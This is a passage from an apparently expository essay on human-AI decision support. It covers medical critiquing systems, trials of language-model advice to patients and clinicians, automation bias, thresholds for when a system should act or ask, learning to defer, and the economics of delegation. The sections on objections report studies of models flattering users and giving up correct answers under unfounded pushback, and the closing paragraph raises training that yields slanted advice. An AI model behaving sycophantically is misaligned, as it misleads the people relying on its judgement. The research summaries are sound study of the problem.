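Critiquing programs avoided much of this difficulty by reversing the order of the consultation, so that the human proposed a plan and the system commented on it. Perry Miller at Yale built the best-known example, ATTENDING, in the early 1980s. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the operation, and a plan for the anaesthesia. For each choice in the plan, ATTENDING assessed the risks to that patient, compared the choice with the alternatives, and wrote its comments in prose.

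Suppose the patient has kidney failure and a full stomach, and the anaesthetist plans to use succinylcholine, a drug that relaxes the muscles very quickly. A useful critique would confirm that speed matters, because the patient might inhale food before the breathing tube is in place. It would also warn that the drug raises potassium in the blood, which kidney failure may already have raised. Both concerns are legitimate, and the anaesthetist has to decide which is greater for this patient. A program that only named another drug would hide that choice.

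Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe's group at Stanford built ONCOCIN to advise physicians on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. It displayed a recommended treatment, and a physician who wanted something else had to override it. Langlotz and Shortliffe report in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983) that physicians complained this was annoying, particularly when the difference was too small to matter, so they modified ONCOCIN to critique the physician's plan instead. In the modified version, the physician enters a treatment first. ONCOCIN then works out its own without displaying it, compares the two, and explains only medically significant differences.

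This has advantages over a ready-made recommendation. The physician has to think about the case before seeing the program's answer, and doesn't have to read a justification for things they already agree with. Any disagreement is also about something specific enough to discuss, such as the dose of one drug.

But a critic needs more knowledge than an adviser, which needs only one acceptable plan. A critic must also recognise other acceptable plans and judge which departures from its own are serious. If it objects to trivial differences, it will irritate users as much as the original ONCOCIN did. Critiquing also takes more of the user's time, and it is of little use to someone who has no plan to offer, such as a patient with chest pain who wants to know what to do. Even an expert may respond to comments on a mediocre plan by improving its details, without ever considering a completely different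 one.

### When the user leads and the model follows

Language models removed most of the obstacles that Finin and colleagues faced. A current model can define a term for a particular purpose, restate a request, correct a misunderstanding and criticise a plan in one conversation, without special programming for each task. The user can start anywhere. Members of the public have still had trouble getting good medical advice from these models.

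Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide how urgently to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

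When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right urgency in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations show problems on both sides. Users often left out important symptoms in their first message, and when a model's reply included a relevant condition, they didn't always put it in their final answer. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar words and received opposite advice. The models contained plenty of medical knowledge, but a physician taking a history would have asked about the missing symptoms. MYCIN would also have prompted the user for them, however tediously,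 though it gave the user too little control of the conversation. These models left too much of the work to untrained users.

The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have made less effort than a frightened patient would. Models that do well on complete scenarios may still answer patients' questions unsafely. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 such questions to four chatbots. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%. These faults were in the answers themselves, because no real user was involved who could leave out details or misread a reply.

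Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the new model more actively raised concerns and asked questions about health. Those are the right things to improve, but the claim is the company's own. Only another trial with members of the public could show whether people now reach better conclusions.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

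People rarely give all the facts at once, even when they know which ones matter. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects language models' performance. The researchers split test instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% when the whole instruction came at the start to 65% when the pieces were spread out. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.

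Laban and colleagues use a school arithmetic problem as one example. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains only 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. When the facts are split across several messages, the melting may come up last. A model that answers before then will calculate three hours and have to abandon that answer once it learns about the melting. The researchers found that models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

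The models' best results fell only slightly. The gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task changed the most. A user who has one excellent conversation may therefore conclude that the system is dependable, even though another conversation with the same facts would have gone wrong.

The simulated user was unusually helpful, because it had every necessary fact and kept revealing them until it ran out. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations are probably worse. But they deliberately didn't warn the models that information would arrive in stages, and a warning would probably have changed the models' behaviour. They also tried having the user restate everything, either at the end or at each turn, which recovered some of the loss. An ordinary user can do the same by starting a new conversation with all the facts in one message.

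Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss in a range of models. If they are right, a more knowledgeable model may not solve the problem by itself, which would also fit the Oxford results.

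### Giving way to an objection

Pollack's callers could object to the expert's advice, and any useful expert system has to allow the same. But the system also has to keep its conclusion when the objection is wrong. MYCIN did this automatically, because only a different fact or rule could change its conclusion. A language model, however, can change its conclusion because the user sounds unhappy.

Laban and other colleagues had tested this earlier, in *Are You Sure?* (2023). They asked models to classify text, then challenged each answer with a remark that added no new information, such as "Are you sure?", and asked for a final decision. On average the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

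*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers with actual arguments, on questions about mathematics and medicine. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers argued for a wrong one, and when it was wrong, they argued for the right one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro adopted the user's answer in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, which is what a user with a good argument would want, and in 15% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Rebuttals that included a citation were the most likely to cause this second kind of change, so a user who brings an irrelevant or misread article may be especially likely to talk a model out of correct advice.

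In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user offered it in reply to their answer than when asked to judge the two positions side by side. This suggests that models change their answers partly out of deference to the user, not only in response to the argument. A decision-maker who disagrees with a model could therefore open a new conversation and present both views without saying whose they are.

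Developers have tried to train this tendency out. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on the company's test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and lower is better. The test covers flattery and agreement in general, so it doesn't measure how often the model abandons correct conclusions. A model that never changed its conclusions would also be undesirable, because the user may have information about the case that the model lacks. The model should prompt the user for the reason behind an objection, and change its conclusion if the reason is good.

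## Do people decide better with a machine's advice?

A language model can ask sensible questions, explain its answers well and stick to a correct conclusion without improving anyone's decisions. In the Oxford study, members of the public who used a model did no better than those who used other sources of their choice. Doctors should benefit more, because they know which symptoms to report and can recognise a bad suggestion. Researchers have now run several trials to measure how much doctors benefit, and two more in African clinics with health workers who have less training than doctors.

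### The human, the machine and the two together

To find out what advice achieves, researchers need to score the human alone, the machine alone, and the human with the machine's advice on the same cases. Many studies measure only the human with and without advice. That is the right comparison for a hospital that has already ruled out letting the machine decide, but it can't show whether the human contributed anything, because a doctor who copied every answer from a better machine would also improve.

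Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation from human-AI synergy. Augmentation means that a human and a machine together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they also do better than the machine alone.

Whether a pair achieves synergy depends on which advice the human rejects. Suppose a program recommends whether to refer each of 100 patients with a suspicious mole. The program is right in 80 cases, and the doctor would be right in 70 without it. With the program's advice, the doctor decides as follows.

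| | The program is right (80 cases) | The program is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows the advice | 68 right decisions | 12 wrong decisions (over-reliance) |
| The doctor rejects the advice | 12 wrong decisions (under-reliance) | 8 right decisions |

Together, the doctor and the program make 68 + 8 = 76 right decisions. That is six more than the doctor alone, so there is augmentation, but four fewer than the program alone. The doctor rejects 8 of the program's wrong answers, but also 12 of its right ones. On a yes-or-no question, a pair beats the program alone only when the human rejects more wrong answers than right ones.

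The table doesn't show how many of the 12 over-reliance errors the program caused, because the doctor might have made some of them anyway. Researchers separate these errors from the ones the program caused by asking people for their own answer before showing the advice, or by comparing them with a group that gets no advice.

### What the reviews found

Vaccaro and her co-authors combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for humans alone, machines alone, and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (augmentation), but worse than the better of the human and the machine by 0.23 (no synergy). The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and dividing by it lets researchers average results from experiments that used different scales.

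The result depended heavily on whether the human or the machine was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people classified material with help from a program that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, so they would have done better to follow it every time. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer. Across all the experiments, pairs beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone, and fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better.

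The type of task also mattered. Pairs did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when they chose from a fixed set of options. They did 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain came from only 34 measurements and could have been due to chance.

Comparing human-machine pairs with the better of the two partners is a rather harsh test. In a small experiment, the better partner's score is partly due to luck, which makes it harder to beat. A hospital also has to choose between doctor and machine before it knows which will do better. The average loss may have been specific to older systems, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

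Newer studies have not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers, all on generative AI, which includes language models and programs that make images. Pairs did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations and worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the machine working alone, and leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the human authors checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

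### Trials with doctors and other health workers

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the rest had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

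Radiologists had already shown the same pattern with an earlier kind of AI that only read X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of most radiologists in their experiment, but on average the radiologists did no better when they saw the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave these predictions too little weight compared with their own reading.

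Some results for language models are more encouraging. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. A model may help more with weighing the many considerations in choosing a treatment than with naming a disease, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

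Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built GPT-4o into its medical records software to comment automatically on each consultation as the clinician entered it. An early study of about 40,000 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. This randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days.

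Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, failures were estimated to be less common with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were so rare that a small benefit would have been hard to detect, and these clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. Expert reviewers did give higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded by clinicians who had the tool.

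The trial also measured under-reliance more directly than most studies do. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) ran a study in Nigeria that could detect errors not visible in the notes. Community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

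The health workers said the comments were helpful, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections did not show that the revised plans detected more disease. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

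The physicians' own plans were not a perfect standard, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Even so, the split between the two groups of reviewers is a reason to give less weight to the better notes in Kenya. A language model is very good at making a plan read well, and a reviewer who has only the notes can't tell whether the health worker missed a swollen joint.

Both clinic trials took place in the first seven months of 2025, so neither tested current models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a more recent trial, from April 2026. In it, 101 American physicians each received six written cases based on real requests from general doctors to specialists. They handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. A program scored their plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate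 or harmful.

The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Some of the gap between the physicians and the AI systems may come from the scoring, which often treated an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Busy physicians are more likely than language models to leave actions implied. The scoring is less likely to explain the improvement with AI, since the same physicians wrote both sets of plans.

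### Automation bias

The 12 over-reliance errors in the table about moles may include cases that the doctor would have got right alone. Psychologists call the tendency behind such errors automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Research on it began in aviation, where computers were taking over watching instruments.

In the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, which they knew was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students often missed it, although the gauges showed it clearly. Students without the aid missed far fewer. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many students took it even though the gauges contradicted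 it. The researchers called the missed problems errors of omission and the wrong actions errors of commission.

Health professionals make similar errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were with no advice. Trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when the advice is hard to check. A language model's advice can be very hard to check, since verifying one paragraph may mean reading several guidelines.

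Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' own plans. Omissions get less attention than they deserve because people usually picture over-reliance as a doctor prescribing a dangerous drug on a chatbot's recommendation. A doctor who reads eight sensible recommendations has no particular reason to look for a ninth, since an incomplete plan can look exactly like a complete one.

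Experiments on automation bias usually plant errors in the advice, so they show how people respond to wrong advice but not how often this happens at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that checked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers did hardly better than chance when they tried to tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is some evidence against copying, but the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

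In Kenya the clinicians' main problem was evidently that they relied too little on serious alerts. Training that made them more suspicious of the tool might have stopped them from following wrong advice in a few cases but led them to ignore correct advice in many more. A clinic therefore needs to measure both kinds of error before it tries to correct either.

### Explanations and other remedies

Giving people a program's reasons does not always help them spot and reject bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked participants to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from a program about as accurate as they were. Seeing the program's answer and its confidence helped them. Adding an explanation did not help them further, because it made them more likely to accept the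 answer whether it was right or wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations, or of displayed confidence, across the experiments in their 2024 review. Their 2026 update appears to contradict this, since people gained more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. But that could happen even if explanations made people less critical, because agreeing more often with a machine that is more accurate than they are tends to raise people's scores. To show that explanations reduce over-reliance, an experiment has to count how often people reject the machine's wrong answers.

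The form of an explanation may matter more than whether one is given. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers gave physicians a model's advice on radiology cases in different formats. The model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points over no advice, and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either gain could have been due to chance, although physicians who received advice did better overall. The researchers describe the effect of format as large.

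Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to replace an ingredient in a meal to make it healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer before the advice appeared, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. These obstacles, called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for companies that want people to keep using their products. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more.

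Giving one's own opinion before seeing the machine's has shown less benefit in work with language models. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised GPT model, which compared their assessment with its own and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and clinicians with traditional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the first two groups could have been due to chance, as could the difference between either of them and the model alone. Both of these groups had to deal with explicit disagreements with the model, which may have mattered more than the order.

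The Nigerian health workers also committed to a plan before they read the model's comments, and they still couldn't tell which comments were good. Making people think first helps if they know enough to judge the advice but would otherwise not use that knowledge. Writing down a guess doesn't teach a health worker whether a urine test is worthwhile. Better advice, or an easy way to check it, is likely to help such a worker more than changing when the advice appears.

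### What stronger systems do to the human's share

Suppose the mole program improves until it is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the doctor goes on rejecting advice at the same rates as before. The doctor still catches 40% of the program's errors, which is now only 2 cases, but also rejects 15% of its correct advice and so gets about 14 other cases wrong. Together they are right in 83 cases, which is better than the earlier 76 but 12 fewer than the program alone. To do at least as well as the program alone, a doctor who catches 2 errors could reject no more than 2 of the 95 correct recommendations.

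A real doctor would notice that the program had improved and reject its advice less often. But people tend to stop checking a program after seeing it be right fifty times in a row, so the doctor will probably catch a smaller share of its errors too. This makes synergy harder to achieve as systems improve, even if the doctor's own skill stays the same. It fits what Vaccaro and her co-authors found when the machine was better than the human.

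The human may still know things that the machine has missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the result would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had prompted it. The physicians and GPT-5.4 therefore made partly different errors. This combined score is hypothetical, and GPT-5.4 might have done better alone with fuller prompts.

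A second opinion can also come from another model. When Wu's team had models review each other's plans, teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, provided that a strong model made the final decision. A human's more distinctive advantage is being in the room with the patient, but in Nigeria this mattered less than one might expect. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had noted improved its comments but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

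All these scores are averages, and a lower average can accompany a better result. In the original table, the doctor's rejections of the program's advice introduced 12 errors and prevented 8. If the 12 were unnecessary referrals and the 8 were patients with melanoma whom the program would have sent home, most patients would prefer the doctor and the program together to the program alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors by how serious they are for this reason, but many of the experiments they reviewed used a single measure of overall accuracy.

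## When should the system act, ask or leave the decision to a human?

Weighting errors by how serious they are also helps decide whether the human or the machine should handle a case. The system can act, ask a human first, or leave the matter to the human. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed choosing whichever of the three has the highest expected value for the user.

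He built the idea into LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

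### Comparing the losses

Horvitz scored each outcome from 0 to 1, but the reasoning is easier to follow in money. Suppose a company has a program that can pay invoices. The figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the action is right (the invoice is genuine) | varies |
| L | Loss from a wrong action (paying a false invoice) | $1,000 |
| d | Loss from leaving a right action undone (a late fee) | $100 |
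| c | Cost of asking (a clerk's time) | $20 |
| r | Share of wrong actions that the human catches | varies |

Assume for now that the clerk never rejects a genuine invoice. If the program pays without asking, the company loses money only when the invoice is false, which has probability 1 − p. The expected loss is

> acting: (1 − p)L

If the program does nothing, the company loses money only when the invoice is genuine:

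> holding back: pd

If the program asks, the company pays for the clerk's time in every case. It also loses L whenever the invoice is false and the clerk misses it:

> asking: c + (1 − p)(1 − r)L

At p = 0.9, acting costs 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 on average and holding back costs 0.9 × 100 = $90. Asking a clerk who catches every false invoice costs $20. If the clerk catches 13.6% of them, a rate taken from the evidence on human approval discussed later, asking costs 20 + 0.1 × 0.864 × 1,000 = $106.40.

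| Expected loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | $100 | $10 |
| Holding back | $90 | $99 |
| Asking a perfect reviewer | $20 | $20 |
| Asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors | $106.40 | $28.64 |

At p = 0.99 the program should pay without asking, even if a perfect reviewer is available, because the clerk's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. At p = 0.9 the program should ask if the reviewer is perfect but hold back if the reviewer is the weak one. Asking the weak reviewer is worse even than paying without asking, because it uses $20 of the clerk's time to prevent $13.60 of expected loss. A designer who never measures r could easily choose to ask here, because asking looks cautious.

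The formulas also give the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Without a reviewer, acting beats holding back when p is above L/(L + d), which is 0.909 here. With a perfect reviewer, asking beats holding back when p is above c/d, or 0.2, and acting beats asking when p is above 1 − c/L, or 0.98. The program should therefore hold back below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.98, and pay above 0.98. LookOut used two thresholds of this kind.

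As the reviewer gets worse, the range of p in which asking is best shrinks from both ends. With a clerk who catches half the false invoices, it runs only from 0.867 to 0.96. The case for asking is strongest at p = 0.909, where acting and holding back cost the same, but even there asking is best only if the catch rate r is greater than c/d + c/L. In this example that is 0.2 + 0.02, so a clerk who catches less than 22% of false invoices is not worth asking about any invoice.

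Horvitz's analysis has no catch rate, and it hardly needed one for LookOut, because the program asked users what they wanted, which people usually know. The clerk, however, has to judge a fact about the world, which may take some investigation. Approving an AI agent's actions can involve either kind of question. A user can easily answer "Did you want this sent today?" but may not be able to tell whether a command is safe to run.

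Real reviewers also reject correct actions, as the clinicians in Kenya did with many valid alerts. If the clerk rejected 15% of genuine invoices, asking would cost a further 0.9 × 0.15 × $100 = $13.50 on average at p = 0.9. Such errors are tolerable when they lead to a late fee, but not when they leave an infection untreated.

The catch rate also depends on how often the system asks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies span of control, an idea from management research about how much one manager can supervise. For AI agents, the limit is how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too high an error rate. In the invoice example, each question might be worth asking on its own, but together they could tire the clerk enough to push the catch rate below 22%. A threshold that treats r as fixed will then send the clerk too many invoices.

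The losses change with circumstances. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is more annoying to a user who is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold directly is still a judgement about losses. A manager who lets the program pay only at a probability of 0.99 or above has implied that a false payment is 99 times as bad as a late one.

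### Whether the probability is right

These calculations need a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the program is right. About 99 in 100 of the invoices it scores at 0.99 should be genuine. If only 90 in 100 are, the program will still pay them all and the company will lose $100 per invoice on average, which is ten times the loss implied by the score and five times the $20 it would have cost to ask a perfect reviewer.

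A program can be well calibrated on average but badly wrong about one group, such as invoices from new suppliers. Fraud makes this worse, because a competent fraudster imitates the invoices that the program scores highest. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. If nine invoices in ten are genuine, a program that scores every invoice at 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which to check.

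### Learning to defer

A threshold on the program's own confidence ignores how likely the human is to be right, even when the program's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the program has a 70% chance of judging one invoice correctly and the clerk a 60% chance, while on a second invoice the program has 85% and the clerk 95%. A rule that hands over everything below 80% confidence gives the clerk the first invoice and leaves the second to the program. Swapping them would make a correct judgement more likely on both invoices.

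Learning to defer trains a system to hand over the cases that a human handles better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared it with rejection learning, in which the system declines the cases it is unsure about without regard to who receives them. They tested both with three types of simulated decision-maker. The system that had learned to defer was more accurate at each rate of handing over cases. The best of these systems beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier. Most of the human-machine pairs in Vaccaro's reviews did not achieve this synergy.

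Training such a system is awkward because standard methods minimise a quantity that changes smoothly, whereas the number of errors the human and machine make between them changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "hand this over" as one more answer the system can give, with a penalty that depends on whether the expert gets the case right. They replace the error count with a smooth substitute and prove that it is consistent, which means roughly that minimising it leads to the best division of cases between human and machine if there is enough data.

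The system needs enough past cases in which someone recorded both the human's decision and the right answer, and this is a serious requirement. A company that has always had either the clerk or the program check each invoice may have few such cases. What the system has learned about the clerk can also go out of date when the clerk improves or leaves. Newer work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with choosing among several experts on a budget. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers experts who receive advice along with the case. This arrangement is common in hospitals, and it brings back the problem of over-reliance, since a doctor may copy a suggestion on exactly the cases where the system is weakest.

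### Advice or standing authority?

In the invoice example, the program has the same goal as the company. Economists have studied what happens when an expert knows more than the decision-maker but has a slightly different goal. The decision-maker can listen to the expert and then decide, or delegate the decision to the expert once and for all.

Suppose a shop has to order umbrellas for the season. Demand could be anything from 0 to 1,000, with every number equally likely. The supplier's expert knows the true figure but wants the shop to order 100 too many. Measured in thousands, demand lies between 0 and 1 and the expert's bias is 0.1. The shop's loss is the square of its error, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. Without help, the shop's best order is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

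#### The best that advice can do

If the shop believed every figure it heard, the expert would add 0.1 to each one. The shop would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would add more, and soon the figures would carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the true value.

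Take two reports, "low" and "high", with the boundary at t. On hearing "low", the shop orders the middle of the lower range, t/2. On hearing "high", it orders the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. When demand is exactly t, the expert has to like both orders equally, or it would give a false report for demand close to the boundary. The expert's ideal order there, t + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two:

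> t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, so t = 0.3

The shop orders 0.15 or 0.65. Within a range of width w, ordering the middle gives an average squared error of w²/12. Weighting the two ranges by how often they occur gives

> 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031

More precise advice isn't credible. With a bias of 0.1, each range must be 0.4 wider than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total width of at least 1.2, but only 1 is available.

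Dialogue can clear up the misunderstandings that Finin and colleagues described, but prolonging it barely reduces the loss from a difference in aims. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) modelled two sides that could exchange messages for any finite number of rounds or talk through a neutral mediator. With bias b, the loss cannot fall below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here, and two rounds are enough to reach that minimum.

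#### Letting the expert choose

If the shop lets the expert place the order, the expert uses everything it knows but always orders 0.1 too much. The loss is 0.1² = 0.01, about a third of the loss under the best advice.

It can do slightly better by letting the expert choose any order up to 0.9. When demand is below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, the expert still orders 0.1 too much. This contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. When demand is above 0.8, the expert orders 0.9, which is the middle of that range. This contributes 0.2 × 0.2²/12 = 0.0007, for a total of 0.0087.

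The cap is at 0.9 because it should equal the shop's own best order in the cases where the cap applies. A cap at k stops the expert whenever demand is above k − 0.1, and the average demand in those cases is (k + 0.9)/2, which equals k when k is 0.9. A lower cap can easily be too strict. At 0.8 the loss is back to 0.010, the same as with no cap, and at 0.7 it is 0.015.

In umbrellas, the typical error (the square root of the average loss) is 176 with the best advice, 100 with full delegation and 93 with the cap. Nearly all of the improvement comes from delegating. The cap becomes more valuable as the bias grows:

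| Bias | Best advice in one message | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 (cap 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (cap 0.7) |

At a bias of 0.3, the expert's advice is useless, and full delegation is worse than ignoring the expert. Capped delegation is still better than either, and it helps until the bias reaches 0.5, where the shop's best choice is to order 0.5 whatever the expert knows.

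Bengt Holmström posed this delegation problem in 1977. He proved that under these conditions the best set of permitted choices is a single unbroken range, as Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. Goltsman and colleagues showed that even a rule involving chance cannot improve on it. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the result to a wider class of problems in which the two sides' preferences are close enough.

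In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegating a decision to an expert with asking the expert for advice. He found that the decision-maker should delegate if the conflict between the two parties' aims is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. One plausible reason is that an expert who expects a veto proposes whatever will get through, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. These results concern conflicting aims, but a company may want a veto to protect itself against malfunctions.

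A human who keeps the final decision may also have less control than the word "advice" suggests, as Johnson and colleagues argued about programs that filter the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes such cases using Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information.

### Where the comparison breaks down

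The argument against advice assumes that the expert adjusts its reports to the shop's response. A program with a fixed error doesn't adjust, so if it always reports 100 too many, the shop can subtract 100 and lose nothing, which is better than any form of delegation. The argument fits better if the supplier keeps retuning the program to push orders up, or if developers train a language model on what people do after reading its advice. Such training could produce slanted advice without anyone intending it.

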